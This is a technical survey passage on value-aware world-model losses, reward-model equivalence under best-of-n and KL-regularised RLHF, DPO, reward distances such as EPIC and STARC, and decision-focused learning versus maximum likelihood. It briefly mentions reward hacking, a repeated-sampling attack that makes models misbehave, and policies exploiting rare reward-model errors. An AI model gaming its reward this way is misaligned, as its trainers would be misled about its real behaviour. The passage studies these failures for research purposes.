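A loss based on return alone is also the most permissive. In the three-outcome example, it would accept a model in which "go" always ends in disaster, because the agent would still make the right choice, to stay. VAML would give that model a loss of about 98. The difference matters if the value of "stay" falls to −1, making "go" the better choice. An agent using Model B would then go, while an agent using the model that predicts certain disaster would still stay.

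### Why the sampled losses can pick the wrong model

Everything above assumes that the program can compute the model's expected value. A stochastic model gives a distribution over next states, and programs usually draw a sample from it instead of computing the expectation. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can give a wrong model a lower loss than the correct one, no matter how much data there is.

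IterVAML and MuZero can be placed in one family of losses, whose target is the squared error in expected value. A practical loss is calibrated if, for every environment and every model class that includes a perfect model, any model that minimises the practical loss also minimises this error. The usual sampled losses in the family are uncalibrated for stochastic models.

The reason is a variance term. If $\hat s'$ is one sample from the model and $s'$ an independent one from the environment, then

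$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V(\hat s')-V(s')\big)^2\Big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[V]-\mathbb{E}_M[V]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\hat M}(V)+\mathrm{Var}_M(V)$$

The last term is the same one as before, and it is harmless because it does not depend on the model. But a model can reduce the middle term by predicting less variation than there is.

Without the harmless term, model A's loss in the example is $0.30+5.75=6.05$. Model B, which is value equivalent, and the true distribution both have a loss of $0+10.89=10.89$. Minimizing the sampled loss therefore selects A, just as maximizing likelihood did. Minimizing it over all distributions would give a worse result, because the minimum is a model in which the disaster never happens. Averaging $k$ samples from the model divides the variance term by $k$, but in this example going is still the best action under the lowest-loss model unless $k$ exceeds 45.

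MuZero has a further problem because it uses the same loss to train the value function. Even a perfect model may sample the first outcome after "go" when the environment produced the third. The loss then pulls the value of the first outcome, which should be 1, towards −10. Over many such pairs, the values of all three outcomes drift towards the common average of −0.1, so the value function no longer distinguishes a good outcome from a disastrous one.

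None of this affects deterministic models, such as the original MuZero's, because they have no variance to reduce. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can be sufficient even in a random environment, provided the values vary continuously over a connected space of states, because the model can then predict a state with exactly the average value. In the three-outcome example, no outcome has the average value of −0.1, so a deterministic model restricted to those outcomes must fail.

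Newer programs also train the predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the next observation. This favours predicting the average encoding, but the value of that encoding equals the average value only if the value function is linear in the encoding, apart from a constant. There are also other reasons to want a stochastic model. The 2025 paper gives the example of using a pretrained language model, which generates its predictions by sampling, as the world model.

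The correction for the model is to estimate the extra variance and subtract it. A similar difficulty in older value-learning methods was hard to fix because it required two independent next states from the same situation, and the environment normally provides one. Here the samples come from the model, which can supply as many as needed. With two of them, $\hat s'_1$ and $\hat s'_2$, subtracting the estimated variance turns the loss into a product of two independent errors:

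$$\big(V(\hat s'_1)-V(s')\big)\,\big(V(\hat s'_2)-V(s')\big)$$

The expected value of the corrected loss contains no variance from the model, so in the example model B again has the lower loss. The correction does not fully fix MuZero's value learning, because it makes the values right on average over the sampled states but not in each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function separately with a standard Bellman-error loss.

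## Theory for reward models: which errors leave the trained policy unchanged

RLHF has no unknown transitions, so value equivalence becomes a condition on rewards alone. This holds whether an action is the whole response or a single token (a word or piece of a word). Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, use the token-level description, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action appends a token.

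### Value equivalence when only the reward is unknown

When the whole response is one action, the Bellman update is just an expected score and involves no function $v$. The set $\mathcal V$ therefore no longer matters, and ordinary and proper value equivalence coincide. A reward model $\hat r$ is value equivalent to the true reward $r$ for a set of policies $\Pi$ if it gives every policy in the set the right expected reward. Choosing between policies takes slightly less than this, because adding the same amount to every response's score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is better. The useful condition is therefore

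$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]+c(x)\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $c(x)$ may depend on the prompt but not on the policy. The token-level description gives the same condition if $\gamma=1$ and the reward arrives with the last token. It also allows any redistribution of a response's score across its tokens, provided that the total stays the same apart from $c(x)$.

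Suppose a prompt has $N$ possible responses. A single policy imposes no constraint, since $c(x)$ can absorb any error. Each additional linearly independent policy removes one degree of freedom, and after $N$ policies only the constant shift remains. For example, let three responses have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and let $\Pi$ contain two policies with probabilities $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ and $(1/2,1/3,1/6)$. A reward model that scores the responses 2, 5 and 0 is equivalent to the true reward on $\Pi$, because both policies choose the second response with probability 1/3, so the error of 4 on that response raises both of their values by 4/3. But an optimiser that can leave $\Pi$ will move towards the second response, which the model wrongly scores highest.

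World models leave more room for error than reward models, because a world model that is equivalent for all policies in Grimm and colleagues' sense can still get irrelevant details wrong. A reward model outputs one number per response and has no such details. Equivalence over all deterministic policies requires every score to be right, up to $c(x)$. Tolerating any further error requires knowing how the optimiser turns scores into a policy.

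### Best-of-n needs the order, KL training needs the gaps

For best-of-$n$ sampling, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. If no two responses tie,

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y\mid x)^n-F^-(y\mid x)^n$$

where $F$ is the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With three equally likely responses and $n=2$, the top one comes out with probability $1-(2/3)^2=5/9$, the middle one with 3/9 and the bottom one with 1/9, whatever the three scores are. Any order-preserving change to the scores leaves the result alone, and the change can be different for every prompt.

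Training with a KL penalty is much less tolerant. Its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so two reward functions with the same optimal policy at the same $\beta$ can differ only by a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse, that adding such a constant never changes the optimal policy. It doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss either.

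*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points to an underlying difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, which is that the optimal policy under a penalty is always stochastic. It gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, and the ratio between any two of those probabilities depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. Without a penalty, it is enough to consider deterministic policies, which show only which response is best.

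The table shows how far the optimisers diverge on the three responses with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, assuming a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. Its last column is the expected true reward minus the KL penalty, which KL training would maximise if it used the true reward.

| Scores from the reward model | True reward, best-of-2 | True reward, KL optimum | True reward minus penalty, KL optimum |
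|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (exact) | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 7, 6, 5 (shifted) | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 (shrunk) | 1.44 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 20, 10, 0 (stretched) | 1.44 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 (uneven) | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| 2, 0, 0.1 (misordered) | 1.22 | 1.66 | 1.25 |

The shrunk model orders every pair correctly, but KL training with it gives the three responses probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The expected true reward is then 1.07, barely above the reference policy's 1.00. Training with the exact scores gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The misordered model gets one of the three pairs wrong, but both responses in that pair are poor, and its scores reflect how much better the top response is. It does better than the shrunk model under KL training but worse under best-of-2, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without specifying the optimiser can't be right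 for both uses.

The stretched model earns more true reward than the exact one. This is because multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so the policy drifts further from the reference than the designers asked. Once the penalty is included, it comes last. In general, the shortfall in the last column is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the optimum for the learned reward and $\pi^*$ the optimum for the true one. For KL training, this is probably the most natural measure of how much a reward model's errors matter to the decision.

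An error of scale is also the easiest to fix. With $\beta=0.1$, the shrunk model gives the same policy as a perfect model would, and developers who tune $\beta$ against an outside evaluation may correct the error without noticing it. No choice of $\beta$ fixes the uneven model, or a model whose scale varies from prompt to prompt.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that learning the reward up to any monotonic transformation should be enough, since the purpose is to identify good responses at inference time. The argument is sound for best-of-$n$, but the shrunk and uneven models are counterexamples for KL training.

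Soft best-of-$n$ falls between these two cases. It draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, so the size of the scores matters even for small $n$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its expected reward approaches that of the KL optimum as $n$ grows, with $\lambda$ in the role of $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the relative gap is at most $M/(M+n)$, where $M$ can be as large as $e^{1/\lambda}-1$. This upper limit on $M$ is about 1.7 at $\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda=0.1$, so with a weak penalty the bound may stay large until $n$ reaches tens of thousands.

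Researchers can grade one reward model under both optimisers without training a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy. It applies best-of-$n$ to this pool and, separately, reweights the whole pool by the exponential of the reward model's score. It then measures both results with another "gold" reward model that stands in for the true reward. The reweighted pool cannot approximate a KL optimum whose divergence from the reference policy is above $\log 8192\approx9$, the maximum for any reweighting of 8,192 equally weighted responses.

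### Changing the equivalence class on purpose

A developer can also transform the scores so that fewer errors matter. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it outscores a random response from the reference policy, with ties counting half. In the example, the calibrated rewards are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 for every row of the table except the misordered one. Order-preserving errors therefore don't affect KL training on calibrated rewards, just as they don't affect best-of-$n$. The drawback is that a slightly better response and a vastly better one can get the same calibrated reward. The policy then maximises its win rate against the reference policy instead of its expected reward.

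Balashankar and colleagues mainly study policies whose outputs go through a further step, such as best-of-$n$, after training. They prove that for any such step, ordinary KL training on some transformed reward produces the best policy. The transformation generally depends on the reference policy, the reward model and the step. Their practical method calibrates the scores and then applies a fixed function suited to the step. It improved win rates by 3 to 8% over other methods, both for best-of-$n$ and for an attack in which someone samples repeatedly until the model misbehaves. Calibration alone also reduced reward hacking in their experiments.

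However, transforming scores can make a harmless error harmful. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a log-sigmoid transformation so that improving an already good response brings less reward than improving a poor one. The paper notes that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to the constant added to each prompt's scores, which preference data cannot determine. The log-sigmoid reduces the spread of the scores 2, 1 and 0 to 0.57. It reduces the spread of the equivalent scores 7, 6 and 5 to 0.006, so KL training at $\beta=1$ would hardly change the policy. To avoid this, the paper proposes centring each prompt's scores on a reference value before transforming them.

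### What preference data can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) had already developed a general theory of such equivalences in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group reward functions by what one can compute from them. A source of data is sufficient for a use if any two reward functions that would generate the same data also lead to the same result in that use. If several reward functions fit the data, the reward is only partially identifiable, but this does no harm if they all lead to the same policy.

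Potential shaping is a well-known harmless change to the reward in a general Markov decision process. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The additions cancel along a trajectory except at its ends. In one-step RLHF the final state has a potential of zero, so shaping subtracts $\Phi(x)$ from every score for the prompt $x$. This is the per-prompt shift in Rafailov and colleagues' lemmas.

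Noisy comparisons from labellers can contain more information than perfect ones. If labellers always pick the better response, their choices reveal only the order of the responses, which is enough for best-of-$n$ but not for KL training. If they err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, how often they err also reveals the size of the gap between the rewards. With true rewards of 2 and 1, they choose the better response 73% of the time, whereas they would do so only 52% of the time if the shrunk scores were the true rewards.

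Unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons therefore determine the reward up to a constant shift per prompt, and such a shift does not change the policy that KL-regularised training produces. Maximum likelihood is then sufficient if these comparisons cover all responses, the reward model is flexible enough, and labellers err in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A decision-aware loss can improve on it only if at least one of these conditions fails.

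Skalse and colleagues stress that the information about gaps depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If labellers are more consistent than the model assumes, the fitted gaps will be too large. If labellers are perfectly consistent, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the scores spread apart, so the size of the final gaps depends on when training stops.

Human preferences may also not fit any set of scores. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures imply score gaps of 2.2 each, or 4.4 between A and C, while the third implies a gap of 0.4. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that in such cases the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model depends on the policy that generated the responses. The fit puts A and C about 4.4 apart if that policy nearly always produces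 B, because comparisons of A with C are then rare, and close to 0.4 apart if it seldom produces B. Someone has to choose which comparisons count most, and the policy that will be trained is at least a reasonable basis for that choice.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more damaging failure in tasks with several steps, where the comparisons reflect both how good a state is in itself and what it leads to. A reward model fitted to unlimited data of this kind rewards the means as well as the end. In the paper's three-state example, with the two parameters set to $\epsilon=0.1$ and $M=10$, the best policy gets an average true reward of 0.75 per step, while the policy optimal for the fitted reward gets −1.

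### Distances that respect equivalence

Squared error is a poor measure of the difference between two reward functions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) points out that a reward and the same reward multiplied by 100 are far apart by this measure but rank all policies identically. Conversely, a reward multiplied by a tiny number is very close to the negative of that scaled reward, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

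Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes potential shaping, which in one-step RLHF amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of data and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

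$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions with a stronger guarantee. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Regret here means the true reward lost by moving from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for the standard version of EPIC and 0.87 for the best simple version of STARC.

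Neither distance suits KL training with a fixed $\beta$, because both treat rewards that differ by a positive factor as equivalent. In the three-response example, EPIC gives the shrunk model a distance of 0 from the truth and the misordered model 0.28, although the misordered model leads to the better policy at $\beta=1$. Both distances are too strict for best-of-$n$, because they put the uneven model at a positive distance from the truth even though it gives exactly the right policy. A distance for RLHF would have to keep the per-prompt centring, but keep the scaling only if someone retunes $\beta$.

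Estimating the distances is difficult too. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. In Skalse and colleagues' test on a simulated robot arm, sampling gave an estimated distance of about 0.9 for two rewards whose true distance was 0, though the estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order. All these methods also need the true reward, or a trusted substitute, for comparison.

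### Low error on the data, high regret

Even a good distance between reward functions measures their difference only on the data used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. On data from a policy that acts at random, Mirage has an EPIC distance of 0.017 from the true reward, compared with 0.069 for a reward model fitted to preferences. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.6 for policies trained on the preference model and −5.2 for those trained on the true reward itself. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reaches the remote spot more often, Mirage's distance rises to 0.397, correctly indicating that it is a poor reward to train on.

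Gleave and colleagues' regret bound accounts for this problem with a factor $K$, the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy for either reward makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the data. The corresponding ratio in RLHF again depends on the optimiser. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so the average error on its outputs is at most $n$ times the average error on the reference policy's outputs. For the KL optimum, the ratio can be as large as $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the range of the learned scores. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* notes that this ratio is always finite, but it can be very large.

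Suppose a reference policy's responses to a prompt all have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly, except for one response in a million that has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 3. The average error on the reference policy's output is 0.000003, and a test set of 10,000 responses has only a 1% chance of containing the bad response. With $\beta=0.1$, KL-regularized training multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling from the reference policy would return it at most 16 times in a million.

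Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch. They prove that for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret, and that regularising the policy does not prevent this. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward after adding the best constant for each prompt, the trained policy's true reward minus penalty is within $2\epsilon$ of its maximum. But no finite set of comparisons can establish that the error is this small for every possible response.

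The example describes the exact optimum, but a real training run may never sample a one-in-a-million response and so never learn to exploit it. Conversely, errors that don't change the optimum can still change how quickly policy-gradient training approaches it, because each update depends on how far a response's score is from the policy's average.

### Removing the reward model

If the policy is all that matters in the end, one could fit it to the preferences directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by means of the per-prompt equivalence. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, and that $\pi$ is the class's KL optimum. For true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 it is the reward function 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which is the original shifted down by $\log Z$. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this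 form into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss trains the language model directly, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In a test on writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence than PPO, even when PPO used the true reward. With the true reward, PPO fell short because it optimised poorly, so a better reward model could not have helped. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

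DPO is a limiting case of decision-aware training in the sense that its loss trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. But the loss is still maximum likelihood on a fixed set of comparisons. Like the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient, its gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly, but no extra weight to errors that reduce true reward more. The loss also depends only on the probabilities of responses in the data, so it doesn't directly prevent the policy from moving probability to other responses. Comparing one-stage and two-stage training on limited data is a separate, statistical question.

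Huang and colleagues drop the reward model in a different way. PPO normally uses the reward model to train another network, the critic, which estimates the value of an unfinished response. The critic learns only from the reward model, which itself learns from the preference data, so Huang and colleagues train a value model directly on that data, freeze it, and use it to guide the policy. They prove that the two methods give nearly the same policy gradient if both estimate values accurately. The proof is almost immediate, because two estimates close to the same true value must be close to each other. It doesn't show that value pretraining reaches the required accuracy.

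A frozen value model can become wrong during training because the value of an unfinished response depends on the policy that will finish it. If the current policy completes a half-written proof correctly 20% of the time, the value of that half is 0.2, but after training it might be 0.9. Huang and colleagues try to solve this by also giving the value model a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, so that it can adjust its estimates to that policy. On three chat benchmarks, their method matched or beat standard RLHF methods while using 30 to 40% less GPU memory and 30 to 45% less training time. The frozen value model still has to generalise to each new policy that training produces, whereas a reward model that scores every complete response correctly is value equivalent for all policies.

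## Theory of estimation: when a decision-aware loss beats maximum likelihood

Given unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, maximum likelihood leads to the best policy. Real datasets are finite and real models are limited, so the question is whether maximum likelihood or a decision-aware loss makes better use of the data. Operations researchers have answered much of this question for simpler problems, such as choosing a route or deciding how much stock to order.

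### Predict, then optimise

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, survey methods for problems with two stages. A model predicts unknown quantities $c$, such as travel times, from features such as the weather. A solver then picks the decision $x^*(\hat c)$ that would be best if the prediction $\hat c$ were right. Ordinary training minimises the prediction error. Decision-focused learning minimises the regret, which is the extra cost of the chosen decision compared with the best one:

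$$\text{Regret}=f\big(x^*(\hat c),c\big)-f\big(x^*(c),c\big)$$

where $f(x,c)$ is the cost of decision $x$ when the true quantities are $c$. In one of the survey's examples, a knapsack has room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Predicted values of 10 and 11 are far too high, but they lead to the right choice and a regret of 0. Predictions of 2.8 and 2.7 are much closer, but they lead to the wrong choice and a regret of 0.5.

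Regret is awkward to train on. It stays constant while a prediction changes slightly and jumps when the decision changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced it with a convex upper bound called SPO+, after their "Smart Predict-then-Optimize" framework. For a linear cost $c^\top x$, it is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_x\left\{(c-2\hat c)^\top x\right\}+2\hat c^\top x^*(c)-c^\top x^*(c)$$

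In the knapsack example, with values entered as negative costs, the SPO+ loss simplifies to $\max(0,\,0.5-2d)$, where 0.5 is the better item's true lead and $d$ is its predicted lead. The loss falls steadily as $d$ rises and reaches zero at $d=0.25$, so it has a useful slope for training where regret has none. Under some assumptions SPO+ is also consistent, meaning that minimising it with unlimited data also minimises regret.

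For two items, SPO+ is fairly similar to the Bradley-Terry loss, since both depend on the predicted scores only through their difference. But SPO+ also uses the true difference in value between the items, and it penalizes mistakes more when that difference is larger. A single preference label shows which response is better but not by how much.

### Which estimator wins

It seems obvious that training for the decision should give better decisions. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, show that this depends on whether the model is well specified. They consider a decision $w$ with cost $c(w,z)$, where $z$ is random, and a family of models $p_\theta$ for $z$. Let $w_\theta$ be the best decision if $p_\theta$ is true. Two ways of fitting $\theta$ to $n$ observations are

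$$\hat\theta^{\text{ETO}}=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_\theta(z_i),\qquad \hat\theta^{\text{IEO}}=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n c(w_\theta,z_i)$$

Estimate-then-optimise (ETO) fits a model by maximum likelihood, then plans with it. Integrated estimation-optimisation (IEO) picks the model parameters whose resulting decision would have had the lowest loss on the recorded data. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average loss on the data.

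If the model is misspecified, the integrated method does better than maximum likelihood with enough data, almost by definition. It converges to the best decision among those that are optimal under some model in the family, while maximum likelihood converges to the decision that is optimal under the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. Sample average approximation does even better, because its regret goes to zero.

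The less obvious result concerns a well-specified model. All three regrets then shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and $n$ times the regret converges to a random variable $\mathbb G$ that differs between methods. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb G^{\text{ETO}}\preceq_{\text{st}}\mathbb G^{\text{IEO}}\preceq_{\text{st}}\mathbb G^{\text{SAA}}$$

The symbol $\preceq_{\text{st}}$ stands for first-order stochastic dominance. For any threshold, regret under maximum likelihood is no more likely to exceed it than regret under the integrated method, which is in turn no more likely to exceed it than regret under sample average approximation. Maximum likelihood therefore does at least as well as the other two methods on both average regret and the chance of very large regret.

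The proof starts from the fact that expected cost is flat at its minimum. Near the true parameter $\theta_0$, the regret is therefore quadratic in the estimation error:

$$R(w_\theta)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the true expected cost. Both fitting methods have the same $H$, so the one whose estimates vary less has the lower regret. By the Cramér-Rao bound, that is maximum likelihood, which has the lowest possible variance in large samples. The integrated method ignores information in the data that doesn't affect the cost directly but would help to locate $\theta_0$.

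Suppose a shop orders stock, and each unsold unit or missed sale costs it 1, so the best order is the median of demand. The shop models demand as normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. It orders the sample mean if it uses maximum likelihood and the sample median if it uses the integrated method. If demand really is normal, both orders are right on average, but the sample median has 57% more variance. With 100 observations, the average regret is about 0.0040 for maximum likelihood and 0.0063 for the integrated method.

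Now suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose median is 0.69. Under maximum likelihood, the order quantity stays at about 1 however much data arrives, and regret settles at 0.043. The integrated method's regret is about 0.005 at 100 observations and keeps falling.

### Models that are almost right

Taken literally, these limits imply that even a minute misspecification can reverse the ranking. Two later papers study the cases in between. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) splits the regret into a constant, a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and a term that shrinks as $1/n$. The integrated method's constant is never larger than maximum likelihood's, and it has no $1/\sqrt n$ term because it converges to a point where the cost is flat. A misspecified maximum-likelihood fit generally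 converges to a point where the cost is sloped, so small errors in the estimate change the cost directly. In the exponential example, this makes maximum likelihood's regret at 100 observations vary by about 0.026 around 0.043. Neither method always has the smaller $1/n$ term, but maximum likelihood does if the model is close enough to the truth, which can decide the comparison when the other two terms are small.

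*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares misspecification with sampling error. It assumes that misspecification shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the sample size. This assumption is a mathematical device, not a claim about real data. If $\alpha>1/2$, sampling error dominates and maximum likelihood performs best. If $\alpha<1/2$, misspecification dominates and the ranking of the methods reverses. At $\alpha=1/2$, the two are of similar size. Maximum likelihood then has the least variance and the most bias, sample average approximation has the most variance and the least bias, and the integrated method is in between on both.

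In the shop example, if demand is nearly normal but its mean is $m$ above its median, the average regret with $n$ observations is roughly $0.4\,(m^2+1/n)$ for maximum likelihood and $0.63/n$ for the integrated method. The integrated method therefore has lower regret once $n$ exceeds about $0.57/m^2$, which is 57 observations for $m=0.1$ and about 1,400 for $m=0.02$. In Lan and colleagues' simulations, where several products share one unknown parameter, the integrated method had the lowest regret in the balanced case.

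The direction of the misspecification matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues prove that a departure from the model causes no bias, to first order, if it looks like a change in the model's own parameters. In their example, the model is normal with unknown mean, and the true density is proportional to $(1+tz)\,e^{-z^2/2}$ wherever $1+tz$ is positive. This density is not normal for any $t>0$, but for small $t$ it is almost the same as a normal density with its mean shifted by $t$. Maximum likelihood can therefore fit the shifted mean and still lead to nearly the right decision.

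### Sequential decisions and partial feedback

All of these results assume that there is only one decision to make and that each observation reveals what every possible decision would have cost. For example, once the shop knows the day's demand, it can work out the cost of any order. Two papers from 2026 each relax one of these assumptions.

In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the rewards and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process from features. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. Planning then becomes a linear programme, which reduces the computation needed to differentiate through the planner. But the predicted transitions also determine which occupancy measures the planner allows, so a wrong prediction can produce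 one that no policy could achieve in reality and that appears to earn more than the true optimum. They correct for this by penalising violations of the true dynamics. On CartPole, the best version had an average regret of about 3, compared with about 45 for ordinary two-stage training, but the gain on an inventory task was modest. All the tasks are small, and in those with a finite number of states, training used the true transition probabilities, which aren't available when learning by trial and error.

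*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers feedback that reveals only the cost of the chosen decision, such as the total travel time of one route. The method combines an ordinary policy gradient, which is unbiased but noisy, with a decision-focused gradient, for example from SPO+, that uses an auxiliary regression to estimate the unobserved costs. On a task of choosing 2 items out of 15, the total regret over 2,000 rounds was about 168,000 for the combination, 199,000 for the decision-focused gradient alone and 400,000 for the policy gradient alone. On a shortest-path task, two standard linear bandit algorithms did slightly better than the combination.

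Benslimane and colleagues' proofs assume that the auxiliary regression can represent the true average costs. If it can, then with enough data its own predictions would be sufficient to find the best decisions. The proofs therefore don't cover a misspecified cost model, which is where decision-focused learning has its clearest advantage.

### The same test for reward models

In RLHF the decision is a policy, so the standard recipe is a form of estimate-then-optimise. Its shortfall, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, is also quadratic near the truth:

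$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big]$$

Only errors that vary across the optimal policy's likely responses matter. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar measure of reward-model quality in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Their measure is the mean squared error in score differences over pairs of responses drawn from the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

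Near the true rewards, the Bradley-Terry likelihood weights the squared error on each pair by the pair's frequency in the data times $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$, where $g$ is the true gap between the two rewards. The second factor is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. These weights affect how fast the errors shrink if the reward model is well specified, and they determine which errors remain if it is misspecified.

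An integrated method would choose the reward model that produces the policy with the highest true reward. Preference data do not allow this directly, because a comparison of two responses does not show how much true reward another policy would earn.

### Two-stage training and DPO under unequal capacities

DPO's maximum-likelihood fit is limited to reward functions that correspond to a policy the network can represent. Comparing DPO with two-stage training therefore means comparing the capacity of the reward model with that of the policy. Shi and colleagues make this comparison assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score each resulting policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

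For example, suppose response A is worth 2, B is worth 3 and C is worth −9, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. A limited policy cannot distinguish B from C, so it must give them equal probabilities. A limited reward model must give them equal scores.

| Limited part | Two-stage training | DPO | General result of Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.21 | 2.21 | Both methods reach the optimum |
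| Policy only | 0.91 | −0.71 | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
| Reward model only | −0.71 | 2.21 | DPO reaches the optimum; two-stage training may not |
| Both, in the same way | −0.71 | −0.71 | The two methods do equally well |

If only the policy is limited, two-stage training first learns the correct scores. For the policy, B and C then amount to a gamble worth −3 on average, so it chooses A 99% of the time. DPO instead fits A's average win rate, which is 63% because A loses to B 73% of the time and almost always beats C. That win rate implies that A leads by just 0.55, so the DPO policy chooses A only 46% of the time. A's win rate against C is so close to 100% that it barely reflects how bad C is.

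If the reward model is limited, two-stage training makes the same mistake. In this example, maximum likelihood puts A ahead by 0.55 and gives a result of −0.71. A decision-aware fit of the same limited model would put A ahead by 5 and raise the result to 0.91.

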